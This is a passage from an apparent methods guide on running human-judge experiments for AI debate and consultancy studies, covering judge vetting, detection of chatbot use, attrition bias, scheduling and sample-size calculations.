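Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who could search the web but had no AI help. They averaged 73%, and two of them, with 90% and 88%, outscored all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Including the two people whom Bowman and colleagues excluded, four of the 20 people tested without AI were exceptional performers. The sample is tiny, but a team that hires ten judges might well find one or two.

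Individual scores varied much more in the group without AI (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points) than in the groups that saw GPT-4's answer (4 to 6 points). Seeing the answer seems to have brought most people's accuracy closer to the model's. A trial with AI help may conceal who the strongest judges are, so teams should test candidates without it.

### How to check claimed expertise

When judges must be domain experts, the team has to check that they know as much as they claim. The simplest way is to verify their credentials. Researchers can look up a doctor or lawyer in a professional register, or write to an academic at a university address.

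Credentials are only a rough guide to how well someone will judge. Recchia and colleagues found that professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict accuracy. That was a weak test because it combined all the subjects, so a doctor's advantage on surgery questions could have been hidden by the results on law and Lojban. Even so, a medical degree is broad, and years of practice in one specialty may be little help in another. A team would learn more by asking candidates a few questions on the exact subject of the experiment.

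Written applications are now much less useful for screening judges. Parrish and colleagues graded their two writing tasks before ChatGPT came out, and a chatbot today could meet all the requirements for a "strong hire" in seconds. Automatic detectors of AI writing are unreliable, especially on short texts, and Xu and Malkin cite research in which human raters did only slightly better than chance at recognising it.

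Paid trials are more informative because candidates do the real work. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid 24 prospective writers $36 each to complete a tutorial and write ten arguments about a new story. Two of the researchers graded every submission, and the team hired the best 14. The trial cost about $62 per writer hired, plus the researchers' time. That is much more than a reading test on MTurk costs, but modest for an expert who will work for many hours.

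Candidates can also use a chatbot to complete a trial, so the researcher has to watch how they work. Recchia and colleagues required participants to record their screens while researching, which makes it harder to use a chatbot unnoticed, although a screen recording won't show a phone next to the keyboard. The researcher can also hold a short video interview and ask the candidate to work through an unfamiliar question aloud, explaining why the tempting wrong answer is wrong. Someone with real training should find this easy, but an impostor would need convincing help in real time.

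Vetting a judge at the start does not guarantee that the same person will do the work. At least one freelancer in Recchia and colleagues' experiment passed the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. A study that depends on a named specialist should forbid substitutes and check from time to time who is doing the work.

False accounts are a related problem. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their MTurk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some people ran several accounts. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) warns that organised survey farms can inflate a sample in this way. It notes that the usual advice is to combine several checks, since fraudulent responses can look genuine.

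AI use appears to be much rarer on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly and matched them with 712,930 of the workers' study submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The workers volunteered their histories, and most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see, so the true rate may be higher.

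AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and expert judging is both long and well paid. Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers. A judge's verdict is a choice, so the detector would miss a judge who asked ChatGPT which side was right.

Approval ratings don't help either, because researchers almost never reject a submission. They approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had explicitly banned AI and there was a payment decision.

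All of these figures come from ordinary research participants. Fraud may well be more common among people who claim expertise, because pretending to be a physicist pays $170 an hour, while pasting answers into a survey pays $1.25.

Asking participants not to use AI is free and may help. Among 50 Prolific participants who were asked, Xu and Malkin suspected none of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, though the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk, by contrast, lowered the quality of the data.

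A team that runs several studies should also keep records on individual judges, because one suspicious answer is weak evidence, but a judge's record across studies can justify not inviting them back. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding those workers reduced the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%.

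## How long does it take to run a study?

A team whose judges read finished transcripts can get from the first training session to the last judgement in about three months. Khan and colleagues, who used language models as debaters, took about 13 weeks. A team that needs people to debate each other should expect to take most of a year. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly people, took nearly a year from their first pilots to their final results. Ethics review adds to these times.

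### Ethics review

Universities generally require a committee to approve research on people before recruitment begins, and a team that spans two institutions may need two approvals. The study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) had approval from an Oxford ethics committee and from a board at the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked. Approval times vary, so a team should ask its own committee before promising judges a start date.

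A committee is likely to notice that in debate experiments somebody always argues for a false answer. A false claim about a vaccine might do harm, unlike one about a science-fiction story, so the team should plan to tell judges the truth afterwards. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every session so that they could learn from their mistakes. Khan and colleagues stopped doing this after training because they didn't want judges to keep improving during the experiment. A team with the same concern can wait until the end of the experiment to give judges the right answers.

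The application should also leave room for changes by describing the range of tasks, models and payments the study might use, so that researchers return to the committee only for something substantial, such as a new group of participants. Khan and colleagues changed their models, prompts and argument lengths repeatedly during five weeks of pilots, which would have been impossible if a committee had needed to approve each new prompt.

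### Three months with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. Pareto had vetted the recruits for reasoning ability and fluent English. They earned $35 an hour, including during training, about twice the pay in the Prolific studies.

Training took a week. Each person judged 24 questions, split equally between debate and consultancy and between finished transcripts and live questioning, and saw the right answer after each one. The training questions were easy ones about magazine articles, while the main experiment used hard ones about science-fiction stories. The researchers used different kinds of questions because real overseers would have to learn on problems with known answers and then judge problems without known answers.

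In the second week, everyone judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then chose judges without using the answers. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality, which left 21 people. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. Agreement therefore seems to have worked for this task, but it is a good guide only if most judges are usually right. On questions where a clever debater fools the majority, the same filter would remove the judges who weren't fooled.

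The judges also had to learn to state their confidence honestly. During training they had seen a quadratic score, which in its usual form penalises a judge by the square of the gap between stated confidence and the truth. A judge who is right 70% of the time does better by saying 70%, which loses an average of 0.21 per question, than by saying 95%, which loses 0.27. Many judges found the score confusing and concluded that they should always claim to be as certain as possible. The researchers dropped it and instead had everyone play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus, which took one to two hours.

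Then the experiments began:

| Start date | Questions | Judgements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | 32 | 567 | First test, with GPT-4-32k as debater |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | Switch to GPT-4-Turbo, using the most persuasive of four drafts |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | A prompt that encouraged debaters to clash |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Arguments revised after a model's criticism |
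| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short arguments against long ones |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Equal word limits for debate and consultancy |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Live questioning of the improved models |
| 20 December | 47 | 953 | Main experiment |
| 10 January 2024 | 24 | 480 | Judges who saw no arguments |
| 12 January | 32 | 519 | Weaker models as debaters |

The seven pilots produced 2,362 judgements and the main experiment produced 953, so about 71% of the 3,315 judgements collected by the end of the main experiment came from the pilots that preceded it. The main experiment supplied only about 15% of the study's total of 6,476 judgements. A team that budgets only for its main experiment will therefore run out of money early.

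Each pilot also needed new questions, because the judges could see only one question per story. Only 200 questions suited human judges, and the pilots used 144 of them and the main experiment 47.

The researchers assigned every experiment to all their judges, so none of the judges could be tested on a pilot question again. If five judges had tested a new prompt, the other 16 could still have judged those questions later, though a five-person pilot would have detected only large problems. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers judge debates themselves while they revise the prompts, which takes none of the judges' time. This helped them quickly notice debaters who repeated quotations, ignored their opponents or conceded.

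The pilots also produced useful results. The sixth, for example, tested whether debate was winning only because its transcripts were longer. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that compared them, and pooling the pilots with the main experiment gave similar results to the main experiment alone. In the main experiment, judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. People who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

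The main experiment took four weeks, including Christmas, with 47 questions per judge. All the experiments were over by 26 January, 11 weeks after the first pilot and about 13 weeks after training began. The judges made 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, a little over nine minutes each. At that rate, a typical judge who stayed to the end worked about 40 hours in total, or only three hours a week. The length of the study depended mostly on how fast the researchers could read the results of one pilot and prepare the next.

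### Nearly a year with human debaters

Michael and colleagues ran pilots in autumn 2022 and collected their data from February to August 2023. Their 19 participants were all employed by New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Most participants took turns debating and judging.

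The judge began each debate by stating how likely each answer seemed. The two debaters, who had read the story, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 750 characters until the judge ended the debate. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story each time, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.

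The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 80% sure of the right answer scored −0.42, while one who gave up immediately at 50% scored −1. Everyone earned an hourly wage, so the score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard.

This design needs three people for every judgement, and two of them must first read the story. It is also slow if people take their turns whenever they like. If everybody logs in once a day, a debate with two rounds of argument takes almost a week. Michael and colleagues let people log in at any time but asked the debaters to work during set hours each week, so that a debate could progress in close to real time.

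The team also saved reading time by usually having two or three people read each story and writing up enough debates on it for everyone else to judge one. But nobody could discuss a story openly until every debate about it was over, so one slow participant could delay the feedback session for everyone.

The team collected 413 sessions in seven months:

| Who argued | Added to the study | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
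|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | At the start | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person as consultant | June 2023 | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debating itself | July 2023 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | July 2023 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Human debate was quicker and more accurate than human consultancy. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, mainly by withholding the evidence against it. GPT-4 was much worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4's debates and its consultancies.

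The dates in the table weaken the main comparison. Debates started in February and consultancy in June, and some participants left and others joined in between. Judges varied a great deal in skill, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right. Some of the gap between debate and consultancy could therefore be due to a change in who was judging.

The researchers checked this with a statistical model that accounted for each judge's ability. The difference remained significant, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.0487), and in a study of this size a small error could change that result. The model also doesn't account for practice. By June the participants had spent months learning to debate and to judge debates, which could have made them better consultants and harder to catch, while the judges were new to questioning a consultant. The practice could equally have made the judges better in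 general. The data don't show which effect was larger.

Michael and colleagues say they were trying to collect as much data as they could with limited engineering time and availability. Still, a team in the same position would do better to treat everything before June as a pilot and start the comparison once all the conditions are ready. Khan and colleagues did this. Each of their judges saw several protocols within the same experiment, and a rotating schedule assigned judges to questions and protocols, so a change of personnel would have affected all the protocols alike.

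### Finished transcripts or live sessions?

Judges who read finished transcripts can work whenever they like. The 400 people who completed Liu and colleagues' 15-minute task on Prolific supplied about 100 hours of work, and no two of them had to be online at the same time. Recruitment limits the speed of such a study. For *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a single researcher spent three weeks advertising on Reddit and LinkedIn and messaging about 300 contacts to recruit people to judge which of two documents a human had written. The Reddit advertisements got about 32,000 views, which led to 324 clicks on the survey. In total, 251 people judged at least one pair. Prolific could supply that many in a day.

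Running live sessions requires a strong reason, because they didn't improve accuracy in the best test available. Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well whether they read a finished debate or questioned the debaters after each round. The researchers also prepared consultancies in advance by having GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant on the judge's behalf. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both in live sessions and with transcripts prepared in advance.

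Michael and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their pilots. When judges could not intervene, human debaters repeated themselves, left basic confusions unanswered and often stopped too soon, because the honest side overestimated how clear its case was. The two findings are compatible because Khan and colleagues' debaters had three fixed rounds with detailed instructions for each, so judges had less to correct. A team could start with finished transcripts, ask judges what else they would have liked to know, and pay for live sessions only if the same gaps keep appearing.

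Several judges can also reach a joint decision without meeting if they vote instead of holding a discussion, because a vote can combine answers given on different days. Carro and colleagues tried both methods, and weighted voting produced the most accurate human groups, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Hackenburg and colleagues needed real conversations for their persuasion experiments. They ran nearly 19,000, most with AI systems and the rest with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. For the human conversations, a persuader and a member of the public had to be online at the same time, so the team opened its matching platform for four hours a day. Participants talked to a human less often than to an AI because a human persuader had to be free. Some were never paired with anyone, and the researchers excluded those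 sessions.

Waiting is expensive when the people waiting are highly paid professionals. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 of their time. A five-minute wait for each partner would raise that to about £44. It is cheaper to invite more members of the public than the professionals can handle and pay them for waiting.

Matching can also bias the comparison between human and AI partners. If human partners are busiest in the early evening, people who arrive then are more likely to get an AI, and they may differ from people who arrive at noon. Researchers should record arrival times and compare conversations from the same hours.

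Speed also complicates live studies that compare people with AI. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems sent 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A live study that pits human debaters against AI would need the same kind of control, or researchers could mistake an advantage in speed for better arguments.

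### Scheduling professionals

The closest evidence on scheduling professionals comes from outside AI oversight and suggests they need plenty of notice. Hackenburg and colleagues gave canvassers the issues seven days ahead and elite debaters 21 days ahead. The debaters also did about eight hours of paid research and an hour and a half of practice. They then held about 18 conversations each, or roughly four hours of talking, so preparation took more than twice as long as the task. All 56 debaters were invited back for a second study, which included two four-hour coaching sessions, and 43 took part.

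Practising doctors and lawyers are usually at work when university researchers are, so sessions usually have to be on evenings or weekends, and it is hard to find a time that suits several people. If each person is independently free for 40% of the slots, a judge who reads alone can use 40% of them, but a judge and two human debaters will all be free for only 6.4% (0.4³). This is the strongest practical argument for giving expert judges finished transcripts or AI debaters.

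A single long session can also work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants decided whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. They worked in person, in separate rooms depending on whether they had an AI assistant. They reviewed 12 cases with up to ten minutes for each, so the task took at most two hours after training, and everybody finished on the same day. They received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. But when time ran out on a case, the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which could make slow readers look lenient.

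A few hours a week may be enough for a longer study, since Khan and colleagues' judges averaged about three. Preparation time is the harder problem. Before the first pilot, their judges answered 48 questions and played the calibration game, which took about nine hours at the average pace. A specialist working three hours a week would need three weeks to finish this preparation, and if they then left, the team would have paid for nine hours without getting any usable data. A minimum commitment should therefore cover preparation and the whole main experiment. In a study like this one, where the main experiment took each judge about seven hours, the minimum would be at least 16 hours. Paying part of the fee on completion would encourage people to stay, as long as those who leave still receive their hourly pay.

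The research team needs to settle confidentiality terms before the first session. A company may want judges not to discuss an unreleased model, and a lawyer or doctor may need an employer's permission to take on outside work. Judges' own writing can also identify them. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation with every verdict. If a study had two cardiologists, their coworkers could easily recognise who wrote each explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues kept their transcripts out of the public data, partly because they often contained personal details. An agreement should state which of the judges' words the team will publish, and forbid judges to include case material from their own work in their answers.

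### When a new model arrives halfway through

AI developers release new models before most studies finish. Khan and colleagues switched from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4-Turbo six days after their first pilot began, so 567 judgements were of a debater they did not use again. Carro and colleagues published their paper in October 2026 using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, but Hackenburg and colleagues had already used its successor, Opus 4.6, in fieldwork that ended in May.

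How much a study's duration matters depends on the research question. Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debaters with human consultants is as relevant now as it was in 2023. Their finding that debate had no advantage with GPT-4 was soon out of date, but the model was not the only reason for that finding. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used the same version of GPT-4 and debate still beat consultancy, which suggests that the prompts and rules explain much of the difference between the two results.

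Using an old model can also make debate look less useful than it is. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If human judges respond the same way, the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy should widen as models improve, and a study that began with last year's model will underestimate it.

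Finished transcripts also help because a team can generate all of them in a few days, so every judge sees the same version of the model even if the judging takes months. A live study depends on the developer keeping that version available until the last session. A team with trained judges can also add a newer model at the end. Khan and colleagues' last experiment, which tried two other models as debaters, took two weeks at most and needed 519 judgements and 32 questions.

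## How many judges are lost, and what does that do to the results?

A team that recruits 100 judges won't get usable answers from all of them. Some never start, some leave midway (attrition), and the researchers remove others whose answers look careless (exclusion). There are also people who will work under one condition of an experiment but refuse another. These losses cost the team different things:

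| Who is lost | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who never start | 13 of the 56 elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues invited back for a second study | Screening and time |
| Judges who leave midway | 46 people who gave up their places in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues | Training and any part payment |
| Judges whom the researchers exclude | 31 people who finished the same study | Full payment |
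| People who refuse one condition | Programmers who didn't want to work without AI | A fair comparison |

### Losses in two recent debate studies

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507, a loss of about 27%. Their experiment on unfamiliar science topics had five conditions:

- **Consultancy:** the judge questioned one AI consultant over three rounds.
- **Debate on the same question:** the judge answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again.
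- **Debate on a related question:** the judge read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might answer a question about an air accident in 2000.
- **Human discussion:** after reading a debate and answering alone, two to four judges discussed it online for 3 to 10 minutes, with one of the researchers as coordinator.
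- **Mixed discussion:** one person read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models, which argued for opposite answers.

The researchers wanted each condition to have similar numbers of people who started out right and wrong about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Where one group was too large, a script removed some of its members at random. Everyone else excluded had failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

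Random removal discards good answers that the team has paid for. The team could instead ask about the general belief first, in a short screening survey, and close each group once it was full. The survey would also cost money, so it makes sense mainly when the main task is long or the judges are expensive.

Carro and colleagues changed the pay during the study, partly because tasks took longer or shorter than expected and partly to get people to group sessions on time. Some participants received bonuses. Average pay ranged from £10.40 an hour for mixed discussion to £19.63 for debate on a related question. Consultancy judges earned £11.48 an hour, and those who read a debate on the same question earned £16.93. Better pay may have made the debate judges more careful or more likely to stay, although average hourly pay also rises when people work faster.

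Liu and colleagues lost fewer people. They kept 369 of the 400 participants who finished, a loss of about 8%. Two of those excluded couldn't identify what had happened in the story from four options. The other 29 had read the debate at more than 400 words a minute, the top of the normal range for silent reading.

The gap between 27% and 8% depends partly on where the counting starts. The 8% for the detective-story study leaves out 46 people who gave up their places and two who ran out of time. With them included, the team kept 369 of 448 people, a loss of about 18%. Some of the 46 may have failed the opening comprehension check, which ended the study for anyone who got it wrong twice.

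The exclusions in the detective-story study fell fairly evenly across the conditions:

| What the judge read | Planned | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate without rhetorical tricks | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| One side kept returning to its opening facts | 80 | 74 | 93% |
| One side used fallacies | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| One side used jargon | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| One side padded its arguments | 80 | 72 | 90% |

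The speed limit is more questionable because it was not in the preregistration, the plan the researchers published before collecting data. Researchers who choose a rule after the data arrive can pick one that improves the result, even without meaning to.

A simple check suggests this rule made little difference. Of the 297 judges who saw a debate with tricks and stayed in the analysis, 174 (58.6%) chose the side that used them. If the 23 excluded judges from those conditions had guessed at random, the figure would have been about 58.0%. Even if all 23 had chosen the other side, it would have been 54.4%, which is still above half but too close to it to be convincing.

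The interface caused some of these exclusions, because the minimum wait before the next speech was based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute. Judges who clicked as soon as the button appeared therefore exceeded the limit of 400 words a minute, and the team paid for answers it would not use. Basing the wait on 400 words a minute would have added at most about 40 seconds to a debate. However, careless readers might then look away until the button appeared, which would make them harder to spot.

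### Why uneven loss is worse

If judges leave at random, the results are less precise, but the team can fix this by recruiting more people. The problem is harder to fix when different conditions lose different kinds of judges.

Suppose a team assigns 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy. In each group, half are strong judges who are right 80% of the time, and half are weak judges who guess between two answers and so are right 50% of the time. The protocols are equally good, so both groups should score 65%. But the debate transcripts are longer, and 30 of the weak judges reading them drop out, while nobody leaves the consultancy group.

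| | Strong judges | Weak judges | Expected right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 50 | 50 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 65% |
| Debate, before anyone leaves | 50 | 50 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 65% |
| Debate, after 30 weak judges leave | 50 | 20 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 71% |

Debate now seems to be six points better, although it did not help any judge. The false gain equals the fall in the share of weak judges multiplied by the accuracy gap between strong and weak judges. Here the share falls from 50% to 29% and the gap is 30 points, so the false gain is about 6.4 points. That is almost two-thirds of the 10-point advantage for debate that Khan and colleagues found in their main experiment.

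If 15 weak judges had left each group instead, both would have scored about 68%. The team would have overestimated how well ordinary people judge but compared the protocols fairly.

A larger study doesn't help. A gap of six points could easily be chance with 200 judges, but with 2,000 judges and the same pattern of departures, it would be statistically significant (*p* is about 0.005). The team would then be more confident in a false result.

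Exclusions can have the same effect if the check comes after the judge has seen the debate. Carro and colleagues asked an attention question about the subject under discussion after the debate or consultancy. If one format is harder to follow, more of its weaker readers will fail the question, and removing them will make that format look better. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to debates only after they had passed a comprehension check.

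The science-topic study shows why the losses in each condition matter. Before reading anything, 51% of consultancy judges and 41% of debate judges chose the right answer to the same question. Afterwards, 49% of consultancy judges and 58% of debate judges did. Debate therefore led by nine points in final accuracy, but by 19 points in improvement.

The protocols can't have caused the gap at the start, because nobody had seen them yet. It may be due to chance, differences in the questions, or uneven losses, but it's hard to tell because Carro and colleagues report their losses only as a total. The groups also differed in their starting beliefs. In the consultancy group, 48 judges were right about the general topic and 32 were wrong, compared with 47 and 45 in the debate group. If judges who started right and judges who started wrong had counted equally in each group, debate's advantage in final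 accuracy would have been 11 points instead of nine.

### Experts who don't want to work without AI

Many oversight experiments need a baseline for how well people do without AI help, but professionals who now use AI every day may not want to provide it. The best evidence concerns programmers rather than judges. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

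In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The programmers listed tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

This time, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

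The study was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. In the raw results, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were also consistent with no improvement. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger and that the data were only very weak evidence of its size.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work, though the researchers thought rising expectations of AI were the main reason. Because the two changes happened together, the study doesn't show whether a higher rate would solve the problem.

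Judges should be less of a problem than programmers in some ways. They don't choose their own questions, so they can't hold back the ones they most want help with. Answering a question unaided may also take minutes instead of a working day. But a doctor or lawyer who relies on AI may still turn down a study with a long unaided condition. Those who accept may be unusually sceptical of AI and might catch more of its mistakes than their colleagues would.

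METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a design in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they disliked. But this design measures only the difference between the two models, not how much either helps compared with no AI.

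An easier solution for an oversight team is to ask every judge for an unaided answer before showing them the debate, as Carro and colleagues did in most conditions. Each judge then spends only a few minutes without help. This wouldn't work if the unaided answer took hours of research, and it doesn't show whether judges would have improved just by thinking for longer.

### Judges who secretly use AI

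A judge who secretly asks a chatbot for the answer stays in the data, but the study loses the human judgement it paid for. Sehgal and colleagues found a low rate of this on Prolific, about 1% of submissions, which would do little harm. If a share *s* of judges copy a chatbot that is right with probability *c*, and the rest are right with probability *h*, the measured accuracy is *h* + *s*(*c* − *h*). Suppose unaided judges are right half the time and the chatbot is right 85% of the time, as GPT-5.2 was on Carro and colleagues' questions before reading a debate. Accuracy then rises by about a third of a percentage point if 1% of judges cheat, and by 3.5 points if 10% do.

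The effect of cheating on a comparison depends on how much of it happens in each condition. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer tasks, so judges may cheat more under a protocol that takes longer, which would make it look more accurate. If 10% of judges cheated in one condition and 1% in the other, the false gain would be about three points.

A judge who copied a chatbot's verdicts could also make people look more gullible than they are, if the chatbot was one of the models that Liu and colleagues used to test their debates. Those models often changed their verdicts when one side used rhetorical tricks, because the team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of them.

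Asking judges whether they used AI will probably miss many who did. In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of the Prolific workers asked directly said they had used AI at least once to help with a study. The researchers also tried an indirect method, in which people reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Only some lists included a statement about using AI, so the difference between the average counts gave an estimate of AI use, 14%, without exposing anyone.

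Yet among weekly ChatGPT users who shared their histories, 68% had used it for at least one study. About 63% of the workers in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like those who shared their histories, at least 43% of all workers would have used it for a study at some point. Some may have forgotten a single use years ago, but the gap between this estimate and what workers reported is too large for self-reports to be a dependable check.

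Workers also tend to use AI for only part of a task. In 40% of the affected submissions, they sent ChatGPT a single message. About half of the affected submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, the abilities that a judging study is meant to measure. A judge might answer 19 questions unaided and ask a chatbot about the hardest one, which would be hard to detect from the overall pattern of answers.

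Ordinary attention checks do little to catch judges who use chatbots, because chatbots pass them at least as well as people do. A team that relies on these checks may exclude honest judges who are tired and keep those who cheat. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which reveals pasted text, and asking attention questions that need a written answer, since chatbots tend to answer them in a recognisable way. Keystrokes reveal less about a judge who only clicks on an answer, so requiring a written explanation is useful even if the researchers never analyse its content.

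AI agents that complete a whole study by themselves seem to be rare so far. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in mid-2025. When they tested agents from three companies, the agents often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. A question such as "Are you an AI system?" is easy to add and may catch some agents, but it won't catch a person who copies an AI's answers by hand.

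### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for lost judges is to recruit more than the study needs. A team can calculate how many by dividing its target by the share of recruits it expects to keep. At Carro and colleagues' retention rate of about 73%, it would have to recruit 273 judges to end with 200 on average, and about 290 to make a shortfall unlikely.

Extra experts cost far more than extra crowdworkers. The 73 additional crowdworkers would cost about $440 at Liu and colleagues' base pay of $4.50 plus Prolific's fee of a third. At the same retention rate, a study that needs 20 physicists would have to recruit 28. If eight of them left after nine hours of preparation at $170 an hour, the team would have wasted $12,240.

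Releasing a study in stages shows how many extra people researchers need to recruit. Liu and colleagues had planned to pause and check the data after 20 participants, but they also paused after 80 and 160. The whole study took 14 days, and it is worth spending that long for the chance to find a confusing instruction before 400 people have read it.

Completion bonuses are worth considering when training is expensive. A $200 bonus for each of 20 physicists would cost $4,000 if they all finished. Each departure after training wastes $1,530, so the bonus would pay for itself if it prevented three departures. Paying it in instalments, for example after training and again halfway through, encourages judges to continue but lets those who have to stop keep part of it. The bonus must be the same in every condition, because unequal bonuses would cause uneven losses. It may also lead bored judges to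 click through to the end, and the team would then have to exclude answers it had paid extra for.

Teams that run several studies can keep a standing panel of trained judges, which spreads the cost of training and lets researchers notice when someone's work changes. The main cost is keeping people available between experiments. Guaranteeing 20 physicists three hours of work a week would cost $10,200 a week. The same guarantee would cost about $2,200 for the 21 judges whom Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour. Panel members also become unusually practised, so their results may not apply to new judges.

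A panel also makes it easier for each judge to work under several protocols, as Khan and colleagues' judges did. Losses can still differ between conditions. METR's programmers worked both with and without AI, and they left more tasks unfinished when they couldn't use it.

Setting the exclusion rules in advance costs almost nothing. The plan should give exact limits for reading speed, attention checks and, if necessary, prior knowledge. Pilot data can show whether a limit is reasonable. If an unexpected problem forces a change, the team should publish the results with and without the excluded judges.

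Researchers should also report how many people in each condition started, left, failed each check and stayed in the analysis, along with their accuracy before they saw any arguments. This takes one table row per condition, and the recruitment platform already has most of the numbers. It would also help explain small discrepancies, such as why the five groups in Carro and colleagues' results seem to add up to 493 people when the total is 507.

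## How many judgements are needed, and what do they cost?

A study comparing two protocols needs about 514 judgements, half under each, to detect a rise in judges' accuracy from 74% to 84%. At 30 minutes each, that is 257 hours of judging, which costs between $5,100 and $103,000 depending on who the judges are. Training, pilots, lost judges and platform fees can make the total cost almost seven times as large.

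### The sample-size formula

Two groups of judges will rarely get exactly the same score, even if the protocols are equally good. A team therefore needs enough judgements for a real difference to stand out from chance. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

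*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *n* is the number of judgements needed under each protocol.
- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies the team expects under the two protocols.
- *a* depends on the significance level, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. For a risk of 5%, it is 1.96.
- *b* depends on the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a chance of 80%, it is 0.84.

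For accuracies of 74% and 84%, (*a* + *b*)² is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.3268, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is 256.5, which rounds up to 257 judgements per protocol. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 260.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the work:

| Accuracies compared | Gap | Judgements per protocol | Total hours at 30 minutes each |
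|---|---|---|---|
| 64% and 84% | 20 points | 72 | 72 |
| 74% and 84% | 10 points | 257 | 257 |
| 79% and 84% | 5 points | 943 | 943 |
| 81.5% and 84% | 2.5 points | 3,582 | 3,582 |

The 74% and 84% come from the New York University comparison of human consultancy with human debate, for which Michael and colleagues collected 96 consultancies and 154 debates. If the true gap is 10 points, a new study of that size would have a 46% chance of finding a significant difference. This figure is useful for planning a repeat, but it does not discredit the original result, because, as Naqvi and colleagues warn, calculating power from a study's own result gives no information beyond its *p*-value.

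The original result was fragile for another reason. The published percentages fit 130 right answers in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, which gives *p* = 0.04. If one of those 130 debate answers had been wrong, *p* would have been 0.06.

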